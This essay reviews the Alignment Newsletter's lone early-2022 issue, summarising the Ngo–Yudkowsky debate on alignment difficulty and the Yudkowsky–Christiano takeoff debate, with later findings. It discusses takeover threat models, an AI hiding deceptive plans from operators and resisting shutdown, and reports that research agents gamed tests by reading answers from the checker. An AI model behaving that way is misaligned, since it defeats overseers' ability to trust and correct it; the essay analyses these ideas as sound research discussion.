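# The Alignment Newsletter, January to March 2022

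## The newsletter and why the quarter had only one issue

The Alignment Newsletter was an email digest of research on AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. Rohin Shah started it in April 2018, when he was a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley. He sent the last issue, number 173, in July 2022. By then he was a research scientist at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. He meant the newsletter to be weekly, and it came out almost weekly for most of its run. In the first quarter of 2022 it had only one issue, number 171, sent on 21 January.

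Much of what Shah covered concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The fear is that such a system might pursue goals its makers never wanted and be too capable for them to stop. In an interview on 22 March 2022 for TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning, Shah called a system misaligned if it takes actions that it knows go against its designers' wishes. This definition excludes accidents in which the system doesn't know it is doing harm. It also excludes the question of what to do when people disagree about what they want, which he thought important but more a matter for politics than for engineering. He made clear that other researchers define misalignment differently and that the field has no agreed definition.

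A digest was useful partly because alignment researchers put much of their thinking into blog posts, many of them on the Alignment Forum, a site affiliated with the discussion forum LessWrong. Shah defended this practice on TalkRL because ideas can spread in days, whereas papers take months to come out even in a fast-moving academic field. The drawback is that non-experts have trouble telling which posts are good. Shah read the posts and papers every week and told readers which ones mattered.

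### How an issue worked and who read it

At a seminar of Shah's group at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), somebody proposed that members take turns finding new papers and emailing the links to everyone else. Shah recounts in *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019) that he was already doing that search for himself, so he offered to do it for the whole group. Over the following weeks he added a line to each link about who might want to read it, and then short summaries. After a little under two months he made the emails public. The first public issue, on 9 April 2018, went to Shah and one test recipient. By the second, he had 141 subscribers.

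An issue opened with its highlights, the items Shah thought most worth reading. Other research followed under subject headings, and news of jobs, prizes, courses and deadlines came at the end. A research item usually had a summary of the work and a separate opinion of it, printed under the summariser's name. Shah thought the opinions were probably the key feature, because people who write a paper believe in it and are badly placed to say how much it matters.

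He kept strong criticism out of the public newsletter, and it went into a private edition that stayed inside CHAI. He thought that about nine times in ten, talking with the authors would improve his view of a paper he had disliked. He also worried that a mistaken verdict could spread simply because nearly everyone in the field had read it in the same place.

All the summaries also went into a public spreadsheet, and Shah half-seriously described the newsletter as a weekly list of changes to it. He used the spreadsheet for literature reviews and to recall what he had thought of a paper.

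The list had 889 subscribers in April 2019. The number puzzled Shah, who guessed that there were only 100 or 200 technical safety and policy researchers in total. He drew 25 names at random to find out who the rest were. Six were researchers with no public interest in catastrophic risk from AI, and he could not easily trace another five. He could almost never work out why someone he didn't already know had signed up. Two years later, in *Alignment Newsletter Three Year Retrospective* (2021), he reported 2,443 subscribers. The share who opened a given email had fallen from just over 50% to about 39%, but the number who did had doubled, from roughly 450 to roughly 950. The list had over 2,600 subscribers in May 2022, according to the wiki entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. So the quarter's single issue probably went to the newsletter's largest audience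 so far, though perhaps a thousand of those people would open it. Others read it on the forums or heard the audio edition that Robert Miles recorded.

### One issue in ninety days

The dates of the last four issues show how abrupt the break was. The titles come from Shah's index of the series on LessWrong. The date of issue 171 comes from the archive on GreaterWrong, an alternative front end to LessWrong, and the date of issue 172 comes from that site's July archive. The date of issue 170 is that of its recording on the Alignment Newsletter Podcast (2021). The email may have gone out a day or two earlier, since the podcast of issue 171 came two days after the text. The recording of issue 173 is from 21 July.

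| Issue | Date | Title | Days since the previous issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 | 8 December 2021 | Analyzing the argument for risk from power-seeking AI | |
| 171 | 21 January 2022 | Disagreements between alignment "optimists" and "pessimists" | 44 |
| 172 | 5 July 2022 | Sorry for the long hiatus! | 165 |
| 173 | about 20 July 2022 | Recent language model results from DeepMind | about 15 |

Issue 145 came out on 9 April 2021, and 25 more followed by 8 December, an average of one every 9.7 days. The average over the first three years had been one every 7.6 days, so Shah was already slipping slightly behind a weekly schedule in 2021. At that year's pace, the first quarter of 2022 would have had nine issues instead of one.

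The quarter's one issue led with a dialogue between Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky on how hard alignment is. Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group in Berkeley, is one of the field's best-known pessimists. Ngo had been the first person to join Shah as a summariser, in September 2018. The other highlight was an exchange between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), on whether AI progress will be sudden or gradual. Shah had drafted the lead summary by early November 2021, so it was about eleven weeks old when subscribers got it.

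After the highlights came one item on field building, the curriculum of Ngo's introductory course, AGI Safety Fundamentals, and then seven pieces of news:

- MIRI's Visible Thoughts Project offered $200,000 in prizes for the first pieces of a dataset of text-based dungeon games, annotated with the thoughts behind the play. A further $1 million was available to anyone who could show they were able to build it at scale. MIRI wanted to test whether language models become easier to understand if developers train them to write out visible thoughts.
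- ARC offered $5,000 to $50,000 for proposals on Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer. Entries closed at the end of January.
- The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, had a purse of at least $100,000 for plausible and hopeful visions of a future with AGI, due by 15 April.
- The Cooperative AI Foundation was starting a fortnightly seminar. Vincent Conitzer of Duke and Oxford had given the first talk the day before the issue came out.
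- The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had put out a concept paper for its AI Risk Management Framework and wanted comments by 25 January.
- A summer fellowship, PIBBSS, sought people from fields such as evolutionary biology, neuroscience and linguistics to work on alignment. Applications closed on 23 January.
- Evan Murphy and others were coordinating replies to the US National Science Foundation, which had asked what it should fund in 2023, in the hope of steering some of the money to AI safety.

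Because the digest was late, readers had little time to meet the deadlines in that list. Someone who opened the email on the day it arrived had two days to apply for the fellowship, four to comment on the NIST paper, and ten to enter the ELK prize contest, which Shah thought would take a newcomer tens of hours to prepare for. Anyone who waited for Miles's recording heard about the fellowship on the day applications closed.

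After a long gap, issue 172 came out in July and contained no research. Shah filled it with notices he should have sent earlier and whose deadlines had not yet passed, mostly job advertisements. Readers who relied on his summaries therefore went without them for about six months, from 21 January until issue 173. He had written in January that he would try to summarise ELK the following week, "no promises", but he never did. No issue covered OpenAI's InstructGPT, a language model trained to follow instructions, which appeared days after issue 171.

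### Why Shah wrote so little

Shah gave two slightly different accounts of the gap. On TalkRL, in the last days of the quarter, he said that the newsletter had not been very weekly for a couple of months because he had been busy, and that he intended to make it weekly again. Another 105 days went by without an issue. In July he apologised and repeated that he had been really busy, but added that he was also "a bit tired of writing it" and so lacked motivation. He said he could not realistically commit to publishing every week.

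The July version deserves more weight because it is less flattering, he volunteered it, and he wrote it after the gap had ended. He didn't explain the gap any further, so the rest has to be inferred from what he had written about the newsletter in earlier years.

In 2019 an issue took 15 to 20 hours, about 15 of them Shah's. He separated the reading he would have done anyway from the time he spent only because the newsletter existed. In the early months this extra time was four or five hours a week, since he was new to the field and wanted to read everything anyway. A year in, it had risen to eight to ten hours, from about a third of his time on the newsletter to more than half, while the total stayed the same. If an issue still took him 15 hours in 2022, the eight more issues needed to match the 2021 pace that quarter would have taken 120 hours, or three full working weeks.

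By 2021 he probably had even less personal use for the reading. In the second retrospective, he recalled that his views on alignment had changed wildly every couple of months during his first year and a half in the field, then settled into a fairly firm framework within which he was filling in details. He had started the weekly digest partly to teach himself the subject, so he could easily have tired of it once he knew the subject.

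Shah also had little help left. When he had fallen behind once before, in the summer of 2019, the newsletter went fortnightly, and he put out a call for contributors that August. By late September there were eight active summarisers with the option of pay, and Georg Arndt had taken over as publisher, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019). Weekly issues resumed, and Shah spent less time on them. But by April 2021 more than half of his nine contributors had stopped writing, and the others wrote only occasionally. He had decided not to recruit replacements, though he would still take anyone willing to commit to about twenty summaries. Two other summarisers still had pieces in issue 170, but Shah wrote all ten items in issue 171 himself. He did not repeat the call that had restored the weekly schedule in 2019 in either issue 171 or issue 172.

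Shah's move from student to employee can hardly account for a break that began in December 2021. He finished his doctorate in 2020, by the dates on CHAI's profile of him, and kept close to a weekly pace through most of 2021. Work specific to early 2022 might explain more. He mentioned on TalkRL that he would probably start hiring for his own team at DeepMind within the month, and that he and colleagues were finishing a project on one form of misalignment, which they hoped to release soon. Both fit with "busy", though neither shows how many hours he lost.

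He chose to narrow the newsletter's coverage, though the growth of the literature is another possible explanation for the gap. In 2019 he expected that he would not be able to keep up, because the amount he wanted to cover had risen a lot within a year, especially after the Alignment Forum opened. When he looked back in 2021, he found that his summaries had become longer. Many of the early ones were what he called advertisements, which state a problem and a result so that readers can decide whether to open the paper. Over time he wrote more explanations, which describe the key ideas well enough that readers don't need to open it, and he sometimes gave a whole issue to one subject. He made room by covering fewer papers, because he had become more opinionated about what alignment researchers needed to know. He warned readers that the newsletter was no longer as good a guide to the whole field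 as it had been.

This counts heavily against the idea that the volume of papers stopped him. A writer who picks a few items a week on his own judgement can go on doing so however many papers come out, and issue 171, with two highlights and a page of notices, is that kind of selection. Volume may still have mattered indirectly, since somebody has to look through the papers before choosing among them. The change of style also meant that an issue could appear only when Rohin Shah had the time and the will to write it, because other people can summarise papers from a list but can't easily write about what he thinks is important.

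In his 2019 retrospective, Shah wrote that it is generally bad for a project to go by "fits and starts", with its quality depending on how motivated the person running it is. At the launch he had privately committed to at least six months. He later replaced this with a commitment to always continue for the next three months, provided most people still found the newsletter valuable. If he decided to stop, he would carry on for three more months while he worked out what should happen to it. If he still held to that commitment in 2022, a silence of 165 days without notice is hard to reconcile with it. But he had also written in the retrospective that he did not regard the newsletter as a weekly obligation, and that a delay was no tragedy when he had other pressing work.

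Besides providing stability, the commitment was meant to avoid wasting people's willingness to try something new. Shah thought that if a string of newsletters fizzled out, readers would learn not to subscribe to the next one, and he singled out an author's loss of motivation as a bad reason to fail. He did eventually lose motivation, but only after four years and 171 issues, so it would be unfair to make too much of the lapse.

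Issue 172 was supposed to restart the newsletter, and issue 173 came out two weeks later, but no more issues followed. Shah does not appear to have announced that the newsletter was over or explained why, and his index page on LessWrong still describes it as a weekly publication. In 2026 the 80,000 Hours podcast introduced him as head of AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind. A plausible guess is that the fifteen hours went to his work there.

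Other people took up parts of the work. The Alignment Forum's page on newsletters lists Quintin Pope's roundups of alignment papers and the ML Safety Newsletter, whose lead author, Dan Hendrycks, had been one of Shah's first two contributors. In October 2022, *Newsletter for Alignment Research* introduced another digest, the ML Safety Updates.

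## The argument over how hard alignment is

Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about how hard alignment is in two long typed sessions on 5 and 8 September 2021, on a chat server run by MIRI, with Nate Soares of MIRI as moderator. Ngo began by agreeing that aligning an arbitrarily capable AI looks very difficult, but he hoped people would never have to do it alone, because at some point AI systems would be doing most of the work. MIRI published the logs late that year. The logs are hard to follow, and both men are often unsure what the other means. Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter is about a page long.

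### Yudkowsky's four premises

Shah set out Yudkowsky's side as four claims:

1. Developers will go on improving AI until they reach AGI. After that, either somebody's AI destroys the world or somebody uses one for a pivotal act first.
2. Both outcomes take plans that change the world drastically, and such plans come from consequentialist planning.
3. Training selects for systems that do impressive things, so in the end it will select for this kind of planning, but it does not fix what the plans are for. Survival and power help with most goals, and a system that pursued them would probably drive people extinct.
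4. No method that anyone has proposed prevents this.

Yudkowsky uses "pivotal act" to mean an action large enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. He expected that in the best case only a few groups would have AGI for the first three months to two years, and that they could choose not to scale it up to a lethal level. Somebody would have to end the danger in that time, because afterwards too many people would have the code. His usual example is building self-replicating nanomachines that melt every GPU, the type of chip that AI runs on. He said he didn't plan to do this, and he uses the example to show how powerful the act must be and how far outside acceptable politics it would lie.

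Consequentialist planning, which is distinct from the ethical theory of consequentialism, means choosing actions by forecasting their results and looking for ways around obstacles to a goal. Yudkowsky sees it as a property of the work as much as of the mind doing it. A cat can catch mice from many starting positions, so something in it must be selecting movements that end in catching one, even if no single part of its brain is running a search. Soares compared a good plan to a laser. To reach a distant result despite surprises, a plan needs steps that reinforce each other and ways to correct its course. He thought that if a 2021 language model were pressed for a detailed plan to save the world, the plan's steps would ignore circumstances and undo each other. A plan that works must be aimed at some goal, but you can't infer which goal from the fact that it works.

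### Ngo's objections

On the first premise, Ngo thought that talk of pivotal acts "builds in doom by default", but he agreed to argue in those terms and suggested two political steps that might count. Governments might monitor AGI projects closely enough for the US and China to work together without either fearing that the other was secretly racing. Or someone might produce evidence of the danger so compelling that leaders slowed AGI development. Yudkowsky replied that countries do not behave like this, and that any monitoring they would accept would fail once the know-how spread. He added that an AI able to persuade the leaders would need superhuman skill at manipulation, which he considered about the worst ability to try to align. They soon dropped the subject because both felt more comfortable discussing cognition. But looking back in November, Ngo said the debate had moved him about 15%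 of the way to Yudkowsky's position, mainly because of the arguments about how hard coordination is.

Ngo challenged the premise that only consequentialist planning can save the world by proposing AI that does only alignment research. He argued that people seek power because they evolved in environments that rewarded it, and that a network trained on mathematics or science gets much less of that pressure. Such a network might therefore understand the world far better than people do before it was any good at taking it over. He began *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, the write-up he shared on 25 September 2021, by observing that AI had solved several grand challenges, including chess, with much less generality than people had expected to need.

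Yudkowsky conceded more than Shah's summary suggests. He thought it possible that a system could prove a hard theorem by combining memorised shallow patterns with a deep search, without becoming dangerous. If a machine-checkable proof could save the world, he would have wanted everyone to work on that at once. But he thought science was harder to make safe because people have to read and judge the results, the system has to form hypotheses about the real world, and it has to design experiments, which is already planning. Alignment research would also require it to write AI code and model human psychology in detail, so he would rather have risked a superintelligence that designed nanomachines than one that did alignment research.

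Ngo's other two proposals concerned the premise that training produces general planners with unpredictable goals. One was to constrain how a system reasons. If its training tasks never lasted more than a few days, it might never acquire the long-term memory needed for a takeover. Or training might bias it towards spending 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people involved. Yudkowsky answered that a system designing nanomachines is lethal if it spends 1% of its time thinking about how to kill its operators. He also doubted that limits learned in training would hold. As he recalled, the language model Transformer-XL was trained on stretches of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) but could handle 4,000.

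Ngo also thought that a mind could have obedience as its rough goal just as easily as making paperclips, the field's standard example of a pointless aim. Yudkowsky disagreed, saying that if you optimise hard for something, you get a system that wants whatever went along with it in training. Soares added that a plan good at getting round obstacles such as fog and mirrors will also tend to get round people who want to switch the system off, since they are obstacles too. People at MIRI's workshops had spent days trying to design a system that would let its operators shut it down without trying to make them do so, and every idea had failed.

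Yudkowsky repeatedly said he was not calling any of this impossible. He expected the first AGI to lack these safety properties by default, and he thought nobody would have time to work out how to add them.

### A system that only states plans

Ngo's remaining proposal accepts powerful planning but tries to make it harmless by having the AI write a plan and letting people decide whether to carry it out. Yudkowsky granted that a planner whose goals concerned only hypothetical situations would be noticeably less dangerous, if anyone could build one. But he thought the difference between such a planner and an agent that acts could be as small as one line of code. When a system selects plans by their outcomes, the people who carry out a plan are part of how it brings about the outcome.

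Suppose the plan is to email a DNA sequence to a laboratory, then mix the proteins that come back in salt water at two degrees. Yudkowsky offered roughly this example when he talked to Shah. For the plan to kill the people following it without their noticing, several things have to be true:

- The system is pursuing a goal other than the one they gave it.
- The harmful step looks to them like a step towards their own goal, or they can't interpret it at all. A DNA sequence easily passes this test.
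- Nothing goes visibly wrong early enough for them to stop. If they test the proteins in a sealed room first, the plan has to get through the test.

A weak planner with a bad goal would probably fail on the last two points, because people would see through its plan. Shah therefore thought the proposal had some value. It doesn't solve alignment, but it raises the level of intelligence at which misalignment becomes fatal. However, training could also make the problem worse. Ngo anticipated the objection that a system rewarded when people approve its plans may learn to write plans that people approve, whether or not they are good.

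Yudkowsky answered that people can't usefully check a plan by reading it if the plan is strong enough for a pivotal act. He said he could write a program that safely printed "Hey Richard, go save the world!", but the advice would be useless. The proposal therefore works only if some plans are powerful enough to matter, too hard for people to devise, and still easy enough for people to check. Mathematical proofs fit this description, but a recipe for unfamiliar proteins fits it much less well. Neither man showed how many of the plans that matter are like proofs.

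### Shah's opinion and the conversation behind it

Shah declared himself in "violent agreement" that consequentialist reasoning is a major danger, that high-impact plans need it, and that people will build systems capable of it. But he gave three reasons for being more optimistic than Yudkowsky. Partial measures such as Ngo's might work until AI was capable enough for a pivotal act. The planning might be aimed at a goal good enough to avoid catastrophe, even without much work on alignment. And he expected some coordination to avoid the riskiest projects. He called the first two only "non-trivially probable". He wished the debate had focused on whether AI that is not dangerous can do better alignment research, which he called a major crux. His intuition was that it can, partly because he expected AI to improve gradually.

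Shah had emailed a draft of all this to Ngo and Yudkowsky on 6 November 2021. Their replies begin *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*, an exchange that MIRI published on 28 February 2022, more than five weeks after issue 171. Yudkowsky objected to the phrase "main argument" because he had fitted his answers to Ngo's questions and would have told someone else different things. Shah had also written that catastrophe follows "unless we find a way to constrain the goals" of the plans. Yudkowsky did not want to rule out other solutions, so the published version says to expect catastrophe "by default". Ngo asked Shah to drop the term "narrow AI", because he meant any system short of world-destroying intelligence and agency.

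One correction changed the substance of the summary. In the draft, Yudkowsky thought it plausible but unlikely that AI could do alignment research, because narrow systems would probably never get better at it than people. He rejected this account and held that research powerful enough to save the world is dangerous whatever kind of system does it. In the published summary, his view is that an AI that helps enough to make a difference is almost certainly dangerous already. The draft claim would be wrong if AI became good at alignment research, but refuting the published claim would also require that the research make a difference and that the AI stay harmless.

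Shah and Yudkowsky then had the debate that Shah had wished for. Yudkowsky complained that optimists keep their imagined AI vague, so that they can call it powerful or safe depending on the question. He asked what safe help with alignment would look like concretely. Shah suggested an AI assistant that labels the parts of a neural network in terms people can understand, or rewrites the whole network as readable code. An assistant could also search for inputs on which another model misbehaves, so that developers can train on them. Yudkowsky said he could produce any number of such ideas and expected about one in twenty to work. He argued that better transparency would give people stronger evidence that a system was planning to kill them, but no way to stop it.

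Shah came away thinking that this was not the crux, and the next day he wrote that the real difference seemed to be how hard alignment is. Issue 171 still called the earlier question a major crux, with "narrow" changed to "non-scary", even though Shah had already partly changed his mind.

The two men never settled why a powerful system would have a bad goal. Shah accepted that a powerful system with a bad goal could cause a catastrophe, but when he asked why it would have one, he felt the answers kept assuming that it would. Soares, on the pessimists' side, had said something similar. He thought most of the problem would be solved if you had a powerful optimiser that only wrote plans for a given goal and stayed open to correction, and that the hard part is aiming it.

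Yudkowsky did not answer directly until 21 February 2022, a month after the issue went out. He gave two kinds of reason. First, training on a precise target gives a system goals that happen to match the target under training conditions, but its abilities carry over to new conditions much better than that match does. For example, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, and they went on to build Moon rockets without caring much about passing on their genes. Second, human ratings contain systematic errors, so a system that learned exactly what produces high ratings would learn that it could get them by deceiving the raters or seizing control of the ratings.

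Both are good reasons to expect some mismatch between the goals people intend an AI to have and the goals it ends up with. Yudkowsky thought any such mismatch would be fatal in a superintelligence, while Shah thought it might well be small enough for people to survive. The first argument relies heavily on a single case, human evolution, and in early 2022 no AI system was capable enough to provide a second.

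### AI as an alignment researcher in 2026

Developers can now test part of what Shah wanted the debate to cover. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* described an experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one. The problem stands in for people supervising AI more capable than they are. The score measures how much of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's full ability the training closes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Two human researchers spent seven days improving four promising published methods and reached 0.23. A team of Claude agents reached 0.97 after five more days, for about $18,000. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the nine agents all ran Claude Opus 4.6, formed their own hypotheses and designed their own experiments.

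The comparison somewhat favors the agents. They worked a total of 800 hours, while two people could have worked at most 336 in their week. The models the agents trained were also small, and The Decoder reported that the gain disappeared in production.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026) went further. In this study, agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on failures such as deception and flattery, one at a time. In an early trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Opus 4.8 on only about 2,400 examples and brought its alignment scores close to those of the released model. The scores cover only the ten failures in the study, and the paper warns against reading them as a measure of overall alignment. It also treats this work as comparatively safe to automate because a benchmark decides whether a fix works, so a human judge's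 mistake can't cause a bad fix to be accepted. Yudkowsky had cited the need for human judges as one reason science is riskier than theorem-proving, and the study avoids that problem through its choice of task.

Anthropic wants to hand well-specified problems to AI so that its researchers can spend their time on vaguer ones, which still seem to need people. *Aligning Autoresearch*, published at the end of October 2026, looked at how AI agents create benchmarks and found that humans still play a pivotal part, especially in coming up with ideas.

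The agents also cheated. Blockchain.News' *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* describes two cases from the April experiment. One agent noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right and told the strong model to pick it, which bypassed the teaching. Another found that it could run code against the tests and read off the answers. Anthropic caught both and disqualified the entries. *Aligning Autoresearch* reports a broader test, HackBench, in which current research agents were not good enough at finding such hacks, and concludes that these agents are not aligned.

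Shah was right that AI too weak to destroy the world can do useful alignment research, at least where a score can settle the result. This counts against a strong reading of the premise about consequentialist planning. The April agents formed hypotheses and ran experiments, two of the activities that Yudkowsky thought made science dangerous to automate. They were also language models, and in 2021 he had doubted that a model trained on text and then on human ratings would ever learn to do science, though he allowed that small design changes might change that. The agents' work does not refute his published claim, because that claim concerns research good enough to make a decisive difference, and a better way to train a small model falls far short of that.

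The cheating supports the part of the third premise that says training does not fix the goal, because the agents raised their scores in ways their developers did not want. In neither April case did an agent try to survive or gain power, so the cases are not evidence for the rest of that premise. The experiments also do not test whether AGI forces a choice between a pivotal act and catastrophe, or whether any known method would still work against a much stronger planner. Anthropic could look at what its agents had done and throw out the bad entries, whereas Yudkowsky fears a system whose first serious failure leaves nobody to do that.

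## The argument over sudden or gradual AI progress

Developers can learn from AI systems' failures only while the systems are too weak to do lasting harm. How long that stage lasts depends on takeoff, the period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to having very large ones. Issue 171's second highlight was a discussion of takeoff between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Progress is continuous if it stays in line with earlier trends, and discontinuous if it suddenly jumps far above them. Continuous progress can still be very fast, because the trend can be steep.

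According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), Yudkowsky had argued about this in 2008 with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to transform the world about as gradually as the Industrial Revolution did. Christiano made a new case for gradual progress in a February 2018 essay, "Takeoff Speeds". On 14 September 2021, six days after his second session with Ngo, Yudkowsky wrote a hostile commentary on the essay, and he and Christiano then argued until after midnight. *Yudkowsky and Christiano discuss "Takeoff Speeds"* (2021) is the log of that session.

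### Christiano's test for a slow takeoff

Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. In the discussion he put actual growth at 3–4% a year, which doubles output in roughly twenty years, so even his slow takeoff would be about five times faster. He expected AI to change the world sooner under a slow takeoff, because weaker systems would transform the economy before the strongest ones existed.

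Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds, with no year of 30% growth beforehand to serve as a warning.

A reply to *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, a LessWrong post, applies the test to a simple case in which AI can replace people at any work and its output triples every year. If human output is 1 unit, the economy first doubles within a year when AI output grows from 1 unit to 3, taking the total from 2 to 4. Four years before that doubling began, AI produced almost nothing and the total was about 1, so with a little human growth the economy has already completed a four-year doubling, and the takeoff is slow. If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling would start when AI produced only an eighth as much as people, with no four-year doubling before it. Growth is smooth in both cases, so a takeoff can fail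 Christiano's test without any discontinuity.

Daniel Kokotajlo had already argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that people give economic growth too much weight in this debate. Yudkowsky agreed on at least this point, saying that caring about GDP felt alien to him.

### How the arguments answer each other

Shah thought the two men were mostly talking past each other, so he listed five ideas behind the discontinuous view and four behind the continuous one, and left out their attempts to answer each other. The other side does have an answer to most of the ideas.

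If a machine does nothing until all 20 of its parts work, adding the last one looks like a sudden leap. Yudkowsky made this point about ideas, saying that an AI with 19 of the 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the final system's intelligence. He also pointed out that the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes did not fly 80% slower than the Flyer. On the continuous view, poor versions of a useful product usually come before good ones. Shah's example was Codex, OpenAI's coding model. Christiano thought it was still not useful in 2021 and expected each version to be slightly less bad than the last, with revenue starting below $10 million a year and then doubling annually. Which example fits AI depends on whether an incomplete system can do part of the job, the way a coding assistant that is often wrong can still save some typing.

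Another discontinuous idea is that a new approach can start with an unimpressive prototype and then improve much faster than the old one. Christiano accepted that single projects often make such leaps, but he did not expect them at the frontier of a crowded field, where people have already found the easy gains. This is the continuous idea that more effort makes progress smoother. Shah ranked progress as smoothest in semiconductors, then machine translation, then coding assistants, according to how much effort goes into each. Christiano thought that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had leapt ahead because work on Go had moved from lone programmers to a large laboratory, and that nobody could repeat this once companies had invested trillions in AI. Yudkowsky replied that money invested in a field does not reach every approach. The Wright Flyer cost very little compared with what people were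 spending on better ways to travel.

Thresholds are harder for the continuous view to deal with. Shah gave three examples. A lump of fissile material stays inert as you add to it, until it explodes. GPT-3 was a larger model of the same kind as GPT-2, but it could suddenly learn new tasks from a few examples. An AI that wants to deceive its operators will do nothing suspicious while it can hide only 95% of what it does, and will strike once it can hide everything.

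Christiano's method was to work out from past data how much improvement extra effort produces, estimate the current effort, and extrapolate. He applied this to AI that improves AI. At some point such systems would double the speed of the whole field, then double it again after perhaps six months, and again after three more. This would be an explosion, but people could see it coming. Yudkowsky answered that a nuclear chain reaction behaves completely differently at a multiplication factor of 0.999 and at 1.001. A forecast from past data works only if the curve is already visible in the data, and in the deception example there would be no sign of it.

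The main precedent for the discontinuous view is the step from chimpanzees to humans. Their brains are built much alike, but only humans have been to the Moon. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting for usefulness, whereas AI developers are, and that a measure tends to grow smoothly when people work hard to improve it. Yudkowsky thought this missed the point, because a fairly small change to an ape's design had still produced general intelligence. The precedent is good evidence that such a step exists, but weaker evidence that engineers would reach it without first building something halfway, since they would be looking for such intermediate systems.

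None of the four ideas about continuous progress deals with the claim that regulation will hide AI's gains. Yudkowsky said that people could already design a vaccine in a day, and that the delay came from getting permission to sell it. He therefore expected little extra growth until an AI could ignore the rules. Christiano replied in the log that factories, solar panels, robots and data centres leave plenty of room for growth, and that it was unlikely that every country would refuse to build them.

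### Whether both lists can be true

Shah believed all nine ideas at least to some degree and was not sure that either man would strongly reject any of them. Yudkowsky had suggested a way to check this when he complained that smooth curves do not usually run from technology through cognition to impact. Each idea concerns inputs such as effort and design, measured performance, effects on the world, or a link between two of these.

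| Idea | View | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| The last missing part | Discontinuous | From inputs to effects |
| Thresholds | Discontinuous | From inputs to performance (GPT-3); from performance to effects (deception) |
| Prototypes that scale better | Discontinuous | From inputs to performance |
| Chimpanzees to humans | Discontinuous | From inputs to performance |
| Regulation hides gains | Discontinuous | From performance to effects |
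| Optimised measures grow smoothly | Continuous | Performance |
| Forecasts from effort and returns | Continuous | From inputs to performance |
| More effort, smoother progress | Continuous | From inputs to performance |
| Poor versions before good ones | Continuous | From performance to effects |

Shah is clearly right that some pairs of ideas are compatible. For example, performance can rise smoothly for years while regulation, or an AI's own caution, keeps the effects close to zero. But the ideas about how inputs turn into performance are compatible only as tendencies. Some technologies leap ahead and those in crowded fields mostly don't, but the first AI able to take over the world can't both leap ahead and have close predecessors.

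Christiano and Yudkowsky did contradict each other on that question. Christiano held that earlier systems would be able to do practically the same things, so if an AI could improve itself explosively in a day, one built years before could have done it in a month and would already have set off the explosion. Yudkowsky thought the fatal system might well be an odd prototype with no such predecessor. Shah's lists include neither claim, though he said the two presumably disagreed about something they had not yet made explicit.

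### The Olympiad bet

Christiano was annoyed that Yudkowsky kept saying events had vindicated him without predicting them in advance, and offered to bet on anything. Yudkowsky described his own story as "business as usual until the world starts to end sharply", so the two expected much the same near future and had trouble finding something to bet on. They considered betting on whether world output would grow by 10% in a year before any catastrophe, but Yudkowsky could win only when the world ended.

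In November 2021, in the comments under the log, they found a disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest of six problems for school students. Christiano set out the terms in early 2022 in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, after OpenAI reported a system that had solved two Olympiad problems:

- An AI built before the contest wins a gold medal under contest time limits in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025. Christiano gave this less than 8%, and Yudkowsky more than 16%.
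- An AI solves the hardest problem in one of those years. Christiano gave this less than 4%, and Yudkowsky named no figure. The hardest problem meant number 6, or number 3 if number 6 was geometry, or if number 3 was combinatorics and number 6 algebra.

Yudkowsky and Christiano staked credibility instead of money. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one bit of credit, because he had given that outcome a probability of 16% and Christiano had given it 8% (log₂(16/8) = 1). If none did, Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit (log₂(92/84) ≈ 0.13).

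Systems from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, and a prediction market on the question resolved to yes with Christiano's confirmation. Both systems failed on problem 6, so the result did not count against Christiano's 4% estimate. Yudkowsky won the main bet, though he too had thought gold unlikely. Traders in the market had put the chance of gold at 40% to 58% soon after it opened in 2022.

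Christiano had written beforehand that a gold medal would raise his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. He had also explained that a win would be weak evidence about continuity in crowded fields, because few people had worked on automated theorem-proving and there was hardly any trend to break. So the bet is decent evidence that Christiano underestimated the speed of AI progress, but poor evidence about whether that progress is sudden or gradual.

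### Steep trends and an ordinary economy

By November 2026 a much longer trend was available. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks now double about every 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold a year. The best models' horizons were about an hour in March 2025 and are now up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks.

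World output has not grown by even 10% in any year since the two men talked, let alone by the 19% a year of a slow takeoff.

The tests may explain part of the difference. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared forecasts based on METR's trend with data from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the forecast task length was 33 times what OpenAI saw in its own work and 41 times what Google saw. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three measures, but mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers have trained their models hardest.

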